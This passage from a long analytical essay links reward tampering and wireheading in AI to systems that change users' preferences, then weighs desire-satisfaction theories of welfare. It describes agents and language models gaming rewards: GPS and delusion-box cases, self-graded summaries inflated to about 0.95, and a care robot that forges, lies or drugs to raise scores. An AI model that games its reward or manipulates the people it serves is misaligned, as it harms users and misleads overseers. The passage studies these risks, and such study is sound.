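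Attachment changed in a different way. People were sadder at the end of conversations with relationship-seeking versions, by about 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. Most of the growth came in the last week, so part of it may reflect that participants were about to lose daily access. They also became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Yet they came to feel less understood by the chatbot over the four weeks, and the trial found no benefit to their psychological or social health. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood, so the two experiments give conflicting evidence about how such relationships develop.

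Kirk and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a chatbot can change what people want, but they chose the chatbot's behaviour themselves, and it was not optimising for any reward from the change. Whether such a change would increase a chatbot's reward depends on what the company rewards. Users of the warm versions became harder to please over the month if the reward is a rating after each conversation, but they may have become easier to please if the reward is how often people come back, since they wanted more of something they were enjoying less.

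## Changing the person as a form of wireheading

When a company rewards its chatbot for return visits, the source of that reward is inside its users. Computer scientists call it *wireheading* when an agent acts on the source of its reward and neglects its task. The word goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which they implanted electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch the current on. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, recount that the rats stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking natural rewards such as food. If changing people to make them easier to please is a form of wireheading, the remedies that researchers have worked out for wireheading should help against it too.

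### The false reading and the delusion box

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that earns reward for reaching its destination and detects arrival only through a GPS receiver. The car finds a bug that makes the receiver show the destination from anywhere, so it stops driving and keeps receiving reward while the passenger is still ten miles from home.

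In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau described an extreme version of this idea using an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. Every observation of the world passes through the box before reaching the agent. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but at each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box, and that program can turn any observation into any other.

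For a reinforcement learning agent, the reward is part of the observation. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent can program the box to show a 1 for ever. Suppose it assigns probability p to having such a box, and expects an average reward of r̄ if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get a perfect reward whenever no box exists. Using the box is therefore better once

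p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that gets a reward of 0.5 from honest work turns to the box by the time it is about 67% sure it has one, and an agent that gets 0.9 does so by the time it is about 91% sure. Doing the task well delays the switch but prevents it only if the task already brings a perfect reward.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent rewarded for reaching a goal can fake observations of the goal sooner than it could reach it, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions can feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent rewarded for learning about its environment would not use the box, because it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself.

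### Program, feedback and inputs

Everitt and colleagues classify such shortcuts by what the agent interferes with. Their running example is a grid game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the reward program's initial settings favour rocks. Two tiles flip these settings between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. Another tile stands for the user, who corrects both settings if the agent visits.

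*Reward-function tampering* is interference with the program that computes an agent's reward. In an example where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, the best policy for an ordinary learning agent is to set the reward for both to +1 and then push everything into the area.

*Feedback tampering* means interfering with the information used to train or update the program. In the game, the agent can avoid the correction by walking around the user. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a form of reward-function tampering, since both leave the agent with the wrong program.

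*Input tampering* falsifies what the program reads without changing the program itself. In another version of the game, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, walk to the goal area and earn reward for diamonds that are not there. The car with the faulty receiver and an agent that uses the delusion box also tamper with inputs.

Language models show signs of input tampering even without training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had several models play text versions of older safety tests, including one in which dry tomatoes can look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the reward it could observe, but only 3.41 on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The prompts did not state the goal, so the model may have thought the task was to make the tomatoes look watered.

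### Why changing people looks like wireheading

In each of these cases the agent manipulates the source of its reward because that is easier than doing the task. Bob's recommender did the same, since it got more reward by replacing his tastes than by respecting them. Everitt and colleagues argue that present-day systems already tamper with their reward process if social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes and if their task is to serve useful content.

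An easy source of reward can also displace a task that would earn more. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward for relieving three internal needs that grew over time, and some agents had a button that reset the needs to zero. They could earn at most 0.75 per episode from relief. On every layout Metoyer checked, they could earn more than that by solving the task, so the best policy was to solve it and press the button once or twice along the way. Yet only 2 of 80 training runs with the button produced agents that solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

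These agents behaved almost at random and did not become skilled at cheating, so the button seems mainly to have kept them from learning anything better. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, agents did the task in every run. If something similar holds for systems that deal with people, a system that can easily change its users might fail to learn how to serve them, even where serving them would bring more reward.

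### Where the comparison breaks down

The false reading from the car's receiver doesn't change where the passenger is, and a second receiver or a glance out of the window would show that the passenger is not at home. Bob the conspiracy theorist, however, scores conspiracy content at 100 because that is what he thinks of it, so asking him again, or more carefully, would produce the same answer. This difference limits one of the standard defences against wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that an agent evaluate the world as its best model describes it, instead of relying on raw observations. A car built this way would gain nothing from a reading that its model showed to be false. A recommender built this way would likewise gain nothing from a fake click, but it would still be rewarded for changing Bob, because its model would correctly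 describe him as satisfied.

A car also only needs to read its receiver, whereas a person is part of the world that the agent is meant to affect. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A ban on altering the source of reward would therefore prevent a tutor from teaching. Everitt and colleagues face a mild version of this problem with cameras, since a robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head. They therefore count only changes beyond an "intended range of variation" as input tampering. One could define such a range for people, but someone would have to decide which changes a tutor may make in a pupil, and the theory of reward tampering provides no way to decide that.

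Altering a GPS receiver wrongs the passenger, not the receiver. But a person has a claim not to be altered against their will, whether or not anyone benefits. If a recommender had accidentally turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist and gained nothing from it, it would still have changed him in a way he objected to. An analysis of wireheading would miss this case because it covers only influence that benefits the system.

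The person may also endorse the result, as Alice does once her assistant has soothed away her worries about her health. It is unclear how much her approval counts, because it comes from preferences that the assistant produced. But we cannot dismiss it for that reason alone, since people's approval of their education also comes partly from preferences that their education produced.

### Tampering with transitions

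Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as *transition tampering*. They agree that a user looks like a recommender's reward function, because the user's response decides whether a recommendation earns a reward, but they argue that the likeness is misleading. The reward function is code that awards, say, one point per click, and it stays the same when the system changes the user. Changing the user alters the probability that a given recommendation leads to a click, which is part of the transition function.

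Their argument also concerns what the system should track. In Everitt and colleagues' set-up, the agent's reward at step t is R(S_t; θ_t), where θ_t stands for the program's current settings. The agent's actions do not affect the intended value, θ_*. The designers of the diamonds game want diamonds whatever the agent does to the tiles, so tampering creates a gap between θ_t and θ_*. A user's interests, θ^T, play a similar role to θ_*, because the recommendations are supposed to fit them. But the recommendations also change θ^T, so there is no unaffected value to compare it with.

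Other researchers have not always kept this distinction. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) cites Kasirzadeh and Evans but describes user tampering as a system's manipulation of its own reward function or feedback mechanisms, a classification that Kasirzadeh and Evans reject.

The label matters because the remedies depend on it. Everitt and colleagues describe several designs that remove the benefit of tampering with the reward function, and Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that three of them do not carry over to recommenders:

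- The agent judges the future by its present reward function, while taking into account that its later actions will follow whatever function is then in place. It therefore protects the present one. In the diamonds game, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.
- The agent treats the user's behaviour as evidence about θ_*, which it cannot change. It goes straight to the user to find out what to collect.
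- The agent predicts what its reward function would have become had it followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that.

All three designs assume that the intended reward parameters don't directly influence later states of the world. If they did, the agent might have another reason to interfere, such as learning from the user's reaction what will happen next. The assumption holds in the diamonds game, where the user's preferences don't affect where the rocks are. It fails for a recommender whose state is a record of clicks, because a user's interests affect what they click on. Engineers can't fix this by leaving the clicks out, because a recommender with no record of what worked would have nothing to learn from.

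The second design is the clearest example of what goes wrong when no fixed θ_* exists. Suppose a woman clicks on one in ten political articles, and after a month of political recommendations she clicks on six in ten. A system that assumes fixed interests has to treat both rates as evidence about the same tastes. It may conclude that she liked politics all along, much as the AI in Armstrong's heroin model attributes a lasting preference to the people it drugs.

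Kasirzadeh and Evans are right that the guarantees do not carry over, but a design can still reduce an incentive without its guarantee. Everitt and colleagues expect their assumptions to hold only partly in many settings, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters. The third design seems the least affected. Even though a user's interests affect clicks, one can still ask what those interests would have been under some harmless policy, as Carroll and colleagues did with random recommendations in their 2022 simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans see more promise in a fourth design, which would score recommendations by a model of the user's tastes instead of by actual clicks.

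### When the person is the judge

The argument is easy to accept for clicks, because a click counter is obviously code and not a person. Suppose instead that the reward is a rating from 1 to 10 that the user gives the day's recommendations every evening. The user's own judgement now seems to be the reward function.

Kasirzadeh and Evans reward a recommender for reading time as well as clicks, and their example suggests a reply to the claim that changing the user is wireheading. The recommender's reward function is still a fixed rule that turns observed responses into numbers. The same is true of a system rewarded by ratings. Its code gives eight points for a rating of eight, and any change in the user is a change in the environment rather than in that code.

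This reply is too broad, because it would also apply to the diamonds game. We could count the two settings as part of the environment and define the fixed rule as multiplying the numbers of rocks and diamonds by their current settings. Flipping a setting would then be a transition, and no agent could tamper with its reward function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary MDP cannot show whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. That depends on which part of the world the designers regard as the reward function, and on the conditions under which they expect it to reflect what they want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares an AI system to a bear that a trainer rewards with fish. It treats the human handing over the fish as the reward mechanism, which puts the human on the reward side.

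The notation of Carroll and colleagues allows both descriptions, since a system that converts Bob changes his reward function by way of a transition.

The better description depends on why the designers consult the person. If they count clicks as a convenient measure of something else, the person is part of the environment, and "transition tampering" is the better name. If the person's verdict is supposed to define success, a system that changes the person also changes the standard of success, and "reward-function tampering" fits at least as well. If the designers use the person's ratings to train a reward model, the nearest category is feedback tampering.

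So the classification no longer holds when clicks are replaced by judgements, but the point about remedies still does. Those remedies need an intended standard that the system cannot influence, and a judge whose standards shift with what the system shows him does not provide one, whether he expresses them in clicks or in considered verdicts.

### Four ways to raise a score

To illustrate the boundary, suppose a care robot looks after an old man, and its reward is the score from 1 to 10 he gives each day at bedtime. He usually gives a 5, because his daughter seldom phones and he misses the opera. The robot can raise the score in four ways.

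| What the robot does | Is the score his own? | Does he judge from true beliefs? | Does the score still depend on how the day went? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters a 10 itself | No | Yes | No |
| Tells him his daughter phoned while he slept | Yes | No | Yes |
| Puts a drug in his tea that makes him content with anything | Yes | Not about the tea | No |
| Plays him jazz every afternoon until he loves it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

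The forged score is the plainest form of wireheading, since the man has not changed and would still give the day a 5. Africa and Ting found something similar when they trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for one-sentence summaries rose to about 0.95, while an independent measure of the summaries' quality stayed near 0.05. The same model scored about 0.20 on that measure when its reward came from outside. In another condition, the models still graded themselves, but the grade did not affect their reward. The gap between grade and quality on summaries then fell from about 0.92 to about 0.55, so control over the reward explains much of the inflation, and ordinary overconfidence explains the rest.

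Some ways of influencing a score don't falsify it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a system on people's stated preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training the raters changed the preferences they expressed, and that the reward functions learned from those preferences became more accurate. The robot would influence the old man's scores in the same way if it explained the scale to him so that a 5 meant the same every week.

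With the invented phone call, the man reports his view of the day honestly, but that view is based on a lie. This is input tampering with a person in place of the program, because he judges days as he always did but the robot has falsified the information he uses. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to move between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. They present this as an exploited loophole and not as wireheading, although it fits their definition of wireheading as manipulation of the measurement process. The comparison with a faulty sensor works well because the lie doesn't change the fact of the daughter's silence. It also suggests testing the scores by telling the man everything and asking him again, after which both the forged 10 and the score based on the lie will fall back to 5.

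The drug defeats this test, because a man who is content with anything may be content with having been drugged. Everitt and colleagues list hedonic drugs alongside the rats' electrodes as ways of increasing reward directly. But the rat and the drug user get the pleasure they trigger, whereas here the man gets the contentment and the robot gets the points. His contentment is real, which gives the robot a defense that the forger lacks. Still, if he gives every day a 10, his score no longer reflects how his days go, and the robot has no incentive to call his daughter, see to his sore hip or bring him dinner. The robot can also keep collecting a 10 every night, whereas the value of Metoyer's button was capped because it rewarded only relief from needs. A painkiller for the hip would be different, because it would remove something he minds and leave him able to judge the rest.

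It is hard to call the jazz tampering in the ordinary sense, because the man believes nothing false, could have switched the music off, and still gives a low score to a day of bad recordings. But suppose jazz is easier to supply than opera, and the robot learned to play it because his scores rose once he liked it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition for recommenders would count this as user tampering, since the robot influenced his interests and increased its reward by doing so. Whether it is also wireheading depends on the task. The robot did what his family asked if they wanted a companion who would widen his interests, but if they asked it to get him to the opera, it did something easier instead.

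A system can still be at fault when people's scores are honest and respond to events, since both are true of Bob's scores as a conspiracy theorist. It can be at fault even if people's beliefs are also true, because a recommender could change someone's politics with a one-sided selection of accurate stories. The comparison with wireheading works for false reports and false beliefs, where the reward no longer matches the facts. The jazz case involves no such mismatch, so anyone who objects to it has to explain what the old man has lost, now that he loves jazz and hears it every day.

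## Do desire-satisfaction theories recommend giving people easy desires?

The old man who learned to love jazz now wants something he can have every afternoon. On a *desire-satisfaction theory* of welfare, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied, he seems to have gained from the change. If he has, the theory may favour giving people easy desires in general. The argument for this has three premises:

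1. It is good for a person to have a desire satisfied.
2. It is better for them to have more satisfied desires, or stronger ones.
3. It makes no difference where a desire came from.

It follows that giving someone a new desire and making sure it is satisfied benefits them, unless doing so frustrates other desires of theirs that matter as much. The obvious desires to give them are ones that are easy to satisfy.

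The simplest version of the theory supports all three premises. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, states it in three theses. Every satisfied desire is good for the person who has it, and every frustrated one is bad. How good or bad it is is proportional to the desire's strength. The value of a life, or part of one, is the sum of these goods and bads. Only *basic* desires count, meaning desires for things wanted for their own sake. If someone wants to switch on a CD player only to hear music, only the desire to hear the music counts.

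In this sense, a desire is satisfied when what the person wants is actually the case, whatever they feel or believe. If the old man wanted his daughter to phone, the robot's lie about a call did not satisfy that desire, even though it cheered him up.

### Parfit's addiction case

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes an offer that anyone who adds up satisfied desires should apparently accept. Someone offers to inject a woman with an addictive drug. She will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. She will always have an ample supply of the drug, so this will never happen. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and she will spend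 the rest of each day as she does now.

She would probably refuse, and if he injected her anyway, she would probably always regret becoming an addict. But Parfit gives her only weak reasons to refuse. She may dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and she will have to remember to carry the drug. Suppose her morning desire has a strength of 8 and her desire not to be an addict has a strength of 2. Each day then adds 8 points and subtracts 2, so after a year she is 2,190 points better off.

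Parfit finds it implausible that the drug has benefited her at all, because the injections only satisfy a desire she would not otherwise have had.

Parfit shows that we would exclude too much if we tried to save the theory by ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain very strongly wants not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire. On Parfit's view, a sensation is painful because the person does not want it, so without the desire there would be no pain. A theory that ignored such desires would imply that great pain is not bad for anyone.

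### Is a satisfied desire better than no desire?

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, rejects the first premise as the argument uses it. He argues that, other things being equal, not having a preference is just as good as having it satisfied, while having it frustrated is worse. He calls this *antifrustrationism*. On this view the addict's morning desires contribute nothing and her regret counts against the drug, so the drug harms her.

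In *Preferences*, the volume that contains Fehige's paper, Fehige and Wessels (1998) say they believe that morality is essentially about welfare and that welfare is about preferences. Someone who thinks that only preferences matter can therefore consistently raise his objection.

A case by the philosopher Fred Feldman supports him. Lois is showing some children a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears another visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She thinks about it and wants not to be eaten, but she feels no relief because she knows there is no danger. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, compares this with a visit in which she overhears nothing and never considers the question. She is no better off on the first visit, even though it contains an extra satisfied desire, and a very strong one if we measure strength by what she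 would give up to satisfy it.

Heathwood still thinks that satisfying some desires makes people better off. To identify which ones, he distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the *behavioural* sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, they want what appeals to them and what they can feel some enthusiasm about. A man who gives his friend the last slice of pizza out of duty wants to do so in the first sense, but in the second sense he wants to eat it himself. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction counts towards welfare, and that Lois feels none.

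This distinction also changes the addiction case. Parfit's addict seems to seek the drug each morning without finding it appealing. Heathwood compares her to a man imagined by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who is merely disposed to turn on any radio he sees. If her desire is like his, satisfying it does not benefit her. But if the drug does appeal to her each morning, Heathwood accepts that it makes her better off, just as we benefit a friend by introducing them to a harmless food or hobby they come to love.

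Heathwood adds in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that Parfit's case may be impossible on Parfit's own theory of pleasure, which holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. Someone who still strongly wants an injection while getting it should then find it pleasant. Parfit could reply that the addict wants the injection and not the experience of having it, but then it is harder to see why her desire should count. Either way, the case is weaker than it first appears. Calling the woman an addict may also bias our judgement, because real addictions cause distress and disrupt people's lives.

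She would still prefer not to be addicted. Heathwood compares this to the case of someone whose severe religious upbringing left them with an aversion to innocent pleasures. The best outcome would be to lose the aversion. If that is impossible, the next best is to enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker frustration.

### Adding desires and taking them away

Losing an aversion is a different kind of change from gaining a desire. To compare them, a theory needs a rule for working out a person's overall well-being from their individual desires. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that every desire-satisfaction theory needs such a rule and reconstructs four of them. He also argues that trivially satisfied desires are a problem for these theories. Lois's wish not to be eaten by a dinosaur seems to be one such desire.

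Suppose a woman has two desires. She wants to read novels (strength 6), and she can. She also wants to play the piano well (strength 4), and she never will. We could give her a taste for crosswords (strength 3), which she can easily satisfy, or we could make her lose interest in the piano. The table compares three rules.

| Change | Her desires afterwards | Sum | Average per desire | Frustration only |
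|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6, −4 | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Add crosswords | +6, −4, +3 | 5 | 1.7 | −4 |
| Remove the piano | +6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Do both | +6, +3 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

If we add up her desires, it is best to do both. If we average them, it is best to only remove the piano desire, because the crosswords matter less to her than the novels and so lower the average. If only frustration counts, the crosswords make no difference, whether or not she keeps the piano desire.

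Summing can also favour adding a satisfied desire over removing a frustrated one. Removing the piano desire raises the sum by 4, and adding a satisfied desire raises it by that desire's strength. If she came to want crosswords with a strength of 5, and got them, the sum would rise more than if she lost the piano desire.

If a woman enjoys both novels and crosswords, averaging oddly recommends taking away the crosswords, even though they do her no harm.

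Counting only frustration has a more serious problem, because it implies that nobody can be better off than a person who wants nothing. A very long and wonderful life that included one boring hour would be slightly worse for someone than never having wanted anything, which most people find hard to believe. Fehige's view therefore blocks the argument for giving people easy desires, but it leaves a strong argument for removing difficult ones. Under all three rules, making the woman lose interest in the piano counts as an improvement.

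Defenders of Fehige's view can reply that she may want to keep her love of the piano even though it disappoints her, in which case removing it frustrates that wish. The other two rules can count this frustration too, but unlike Fehige's, they let new satisfied desires outweigh it. That is an advantage of Fehige's rule for anyone who thinks that satisfying new desires cannot make up for changing people against their will. But the rule protects her only if her wish still counts after she has lost it along with her interest in the piano.

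### Preferences about a life as a whole

The three rules treat a person's desires as separate items on a list. *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991) objects to maximising the satisfaction of wants as such, because doing so seems to treat wants as if they existed apart from the people who have them. On this view, preference utilitarians should care about how people's lives go.

Parfit's alternative to summing has a similar motivation. His global theory counts only *global* preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. All other preferences are *local*. The woman in the addiction case would prefer not to become an addict, and if she became one she would prefer to stop. Her desire for this morning's injection does not count separately, because she already took all such desires into account when she formed her preference about being an addict.

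Parfit supports the global theory with a second case. He imagines choosing between fifty superb years, full of love and achievement, and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If each superb year is worth 1,000 and each drab year is worth 1, the drab life has the higher sum once it lasts more than 50,000 years. Parfit does not believe the drab life would be better for him, however long it lasted, and he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he had.

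Heathwood replies that this last detail weakens the case against summing. If Parfit spent his drab life wishing that he had the other life, that wish would be frustrated every day, and the sum must include that frustration, which could easily outweigh a few small pleasures.

For the case in which the man had no such wish, Heathwood offers a step-by-step argument that the drab life is better. A hundred years, each 95% as good as a superb year, seem better than fifty superb years. Two hundred years, each 95% as good as those, seem better again. After about 90 such steps, each year is worth only a hundredth of a superb year, but each life seemed better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last life is better than the first. Some philosophers deny that it is transitive. Anyone who accepts that it is but rejects the conclusion has to find a step at which doubling the length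 is not worth a 5% loss of quality, and no particular step looks like a good candidate.

It is also hard to say which preferences are global. As Heathwood points out, a young man's hope of becoming a philosopher is not about his whole life. And if a preference about part of a life can count as global, it is unclear why a preference about this morning's injection, considered as a whole, should not count too.

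The global theory's main limitation here is that it handles only unwelcome changes. Parfit's addict prefers not to be an addict both before and after the injection. But Bob is glad to be a conspiracy theorist once he has become one, and the old man is glad that he loves jazz. Their preferences about their lives may well have changed along with their tastes. If so, the global theory cannot simply rely on a preference they held both before and after the change.

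Parfit discusses choices that people would endorse whichever way they went. Someone can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and would regret neither. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, Parfit concludes that staying at home gives him the better evening. By the same reasoning, if Bob would be mildly content as he is and delighted as a conspiracy theorist, he would be better off converted. On the global theory, an addiction that someone regrets makes him worse off, but a change thorough enough that he does not regret it can make him better off.

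### Does it matter where a desire came from?

Many people would say that Bob's new desires should not count because of how he got them. One way to develop this thought is to count only *informed* or *idealised* desires, those people would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Richard Arneson once equated a person's welfare with the satisfaction of what they would prefer for themselves after long, calm and fully informed deliberation. In his paper in the volume edited by Fehige and Wessels, Richard Brandt proposes that a single preference is open to rational criticism if it would change when the person vividly imagined the established facts. He lists faults that such reflection can expose, including false beliefs, unpleasant facts that the person overlooked, passing moods and the suggestions of teachers.

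This test could exclude Bob's taste for conspiracy theories, if he would lose it on learning that they are false. It is much less likely to exclude the old man's love of jazz, because he might enjoy the afternoon's record as much as before even if he knew exactly how and why the robot taught him to like jazz. A craving for a drug may also persist however much the person learns. Idealisation therefore removes desires that depend on ignorance or error, but manipulation can produce desires that depend on neither.

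Heathwood also argues that desire-satisfaction theories don't need idealisation to deal with mistakes. Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing it is polluted. Quenching his thirst is good for him in itself, as we can see by imagining that his life ended just before he fell ill. Drinking is bad for him overall because the illness frustrates many of his other desires. The simple theory already gives this result, since it counts all the desires that drinking satisfies or frustrates, including later ones.

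A more direct approach is to exclude desires produced by manipulation, however well informed they are. Some philosophers count only *autonomous* desires, those that are a person's own in some suitable sense. Heathwood tests this idea on a man who stays up late watching shopping channels and comes to long for a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. Usually the desire will have vanished by the time the vacuum cleaner arrives, so he gets nothing from owning it, and he may have spent money he needed for something else. Both results follow from the simple theory. But if he is delighted when it arrives, stays pleased with it and can afford it, Heathwood maintains that he is better off. In Heathwood's view, an objectionable origin does not by itself make a desire defective, and it would be paternalistic to insist otherwise.

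One might answer that the man doesn't "really" want it. Heathwood argues that we can only make sense of an inauthentic desire as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires. If satisfying it would frustrate those, the sum already includes that frustration.

That reply works better for shoppers than for converts. If someone changes all of a person's related desires together, no old desire is left to conflict with the new ones. More complete manipulation therefore produces more authentic desires by Heathwood's test. This seems backwards, and it is the best reason to look for another account of authenticity.

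Marcus Willaschek, in another paper in *Preferences*, argues that whether a motive is authentic depends on a procedure, but that the procedure presupposes a standard largely independent of the person's actual motives. If he is right, a theory that excludes manipulated desires is not based on desires alone. According to what Parfit calls *objective list* theories, some things are bad for people whether or not they mind them, and he gives being manipulated as a possible example. Someone who objects to Bob's conversion even though Bob is now delighted with it may hold a theory of this kind without realising it.

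A restriction on the origins of desires must also avoid excluding too many of them, since parents, teachers and friends shape almost everything people want. It has to distinguish desires produced by manipulation from those produced by education, and from *adaptive preferences*, which people form or drop in response to what is available.

### When does a person have to have the desire?

The theories considered so far mostly leave open whether a desire has to exist at the time it is satisfied. Heathwood's 2005 version requires *concurrence*, which means that a person benefits only if they get the thing while they still want it. If a woman wants fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, when she no longer cares about it, her fame does her no good, no matter how long she wanted it beforehand.

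Parfit argues that some desires count even after the person who had them has died. He imagines a father in exile who tried hard to bring up his children well. Unknown to him, their lives go badly because of mistakes he made, so he has failed at something he cared about deeply. On a theory that counts people's desires about their own lives, this is bad for him even though he never learns of it. If so, it should make no difference if the children's lives fall apart only after his death, since death merely guarantees that he will never know.

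The father died without changing his mind, whereas Bob changed his. Parfit distinguishes desires that are *conditional on their own persistence* from those that are not. A wish for ice cream this evening normally lapses if the person has lost their appetite by then. But when Parfit wishes that a sick stranger he met should recover, he wants the recovery whether or not he still thinks about it. The old man's desire for opera is probably like the wish for ice cream. He wanted to go because he would enjoy it, so once he prefers jazz, little of the earlier desire remains to be frustrated. Bob's aversion to conspiracy theories is more like the wish for the stranger's recovery. He did not want to believe them at any time, especially if he would like believing them.

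The table applies three answers to Bob over three steps, using the same scores as before, so inaction again earns 10 a step.

| Desires that count at each step | Constant influence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Those he has then and those he has lost | −100 + 0 + 0 = −100 | 30 |
| Those he had at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 30 |

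In the second row, his old aversion cancels his new enthusiasm at every later step. If the aversion kept only a fraction w of its strength, each step after the first would be worth 100 − 100w. Leaving him alone would then be better at every horizon if w were at least 0.9, but below that the system would gain by converting him if it had enough time.

Real-time reward matches the first row, so it is close to Heathwood's theory with concurrence. It is narrower in one way, because it uses a person's preferences at each step only to score that step, while Heathwood would also include desires about other times. The philosopher R. M. Hare similarly proposed counting only "now-for-now" desires, which are about the same time at which a person has them.

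Real-time reward also differs slightly from Heathwood's view in timing, because it scores each step by the state in which the step begins. If a man orders the hair-cutting vacuum cleaner, receives it and loses interest within a single step, the system earns full reward for something that Heathwood thinks did him no good. Shorter steps would reduce the problem.

Concurrence makes it easy to change people without frustrating their desires. While Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, his wish not to become a conspiracy theorist is satisfied. Once he becomes one, he no longer has that wish, so it cannot be frustrated. The same applies to the woman who wanted to keep her love of the piano. Counting only frustration would not protect her for long on this view, because her wish to keep that love would disappear along with it.

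Counting lost desires also creates problems. Suppose a man wanted to drive trains throughout his childhood and now wants to teach. It would be strange to tell him that he would be better off driving trains because he had that desire for longer. Parfit suggests that it may be a weakness in a theory if how long someone had a past desire affects its importance. Pettigrew's weighting of past, present and future selves allows for compromise, though someone still has to choose the weights. The distinction between conditional and unconditional desires handles this case more neatly, since few adults think they should honour a childhood ambition they have outgrown, and most children would probably agree if they understood the question.

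### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers think that a thorough change of desires can be good for people. Heathwood tests his own view on a case he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you to a city that does not appeal to you, with new friends you have no wish to meet and a career that does not interest you. You could never go home, see your family or return to your old work. But you would also take a "complacency pill", which would gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one. Your present life is decent but has some disappointments, and the new one would satisfy far more of the desires you would have in it.

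Heathwood believes that you would be better off in the new life. He judges each possible life by the desires you would have while living it, an approach the philosopher Eden Lin calls *Same World Subjectivism*. Krister Bykvist has defended a version of this approach that counts only global preferences. The alternative is to judge every possible life by the desires you actually have. That would count against the Brand-New Life, but it would also count against trying an unfamiliar cuisine that you do not want now but would love once you tried it. The alternative also makes the verdict depend on your choice. If you turn the billionaire down, the new life would have been worse for you, but if you accept, your actual desires are the new ones and the new life is better.

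*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, makes a similar argument, using Arneson himself as the example. A hypothetical pill would replace what he cares about and leave him better off on every general measure of subjective well-being, including how far his desires are satisfied. He would not be deceived about anything, and his new relationships would be real. If subjective well-being is all that matters for him, and more of it over a lifetime is always better, he should take the pill.

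Even on Heathwood's simple theory, the desires that are easiest to satisfy are not always the best ones to have. He compares a man who likes piped background music and mashed potatoes with a twin who likes Mozart and fine cooking. The twin may be better off, because people tend to tire of mediocre things and want good ones more intensely. A desire that fades through boredom stops adding to well-being, however easy it was to satisfy. But Heathwood accepts that this depends on circumstances. Someone who will never be able to afford concerts and expensive dinners is probably better off keeping the simpler tastes.

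Heathwood would not choose the Brand-New Life, but he does not think refusing it is irrational. A theory of welfare would imply that it is irrational only if rational people always aim at what is best for themselves, and Parfit argues at length in *Reasons and Persons* that this is false. Heathwood also points out that people care about more than their welfare. A man who spends his days counting blades of grass may be well off if that is what he wants, even though his life lacks achievement. Similarly, someone could think the pill would make Arneson better off but his life less admirable.

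The step from benefit to recommendation is even weaker when one person changes another's desires. According to Heathwood, if something would be good for a person, that person has a reason to bring it about, but this alone may not give anyone else a reason to. The old man could have had a reason to learn to like jazz even if the robot had no reason to teach him. Heathwood's theory therefore supports the claim that easy desires can benefit people, but it does not recommend that others induce them. A utilitarian who holds that everyone ought to maximise welfare cannot make this distinction, and neither can anyone who aims to maximise the total satisfaction of another person's desires.

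## When becoming easier to please is good for a person

The old man could have learned to love jazz without a robot, since people often change their own desires to fit what they can have. Philosophers have recommended this for more than two thousand years. Others distrust it, because people also stop wanting things that someone is wrongly keeping from them.

### Wanting what one can have

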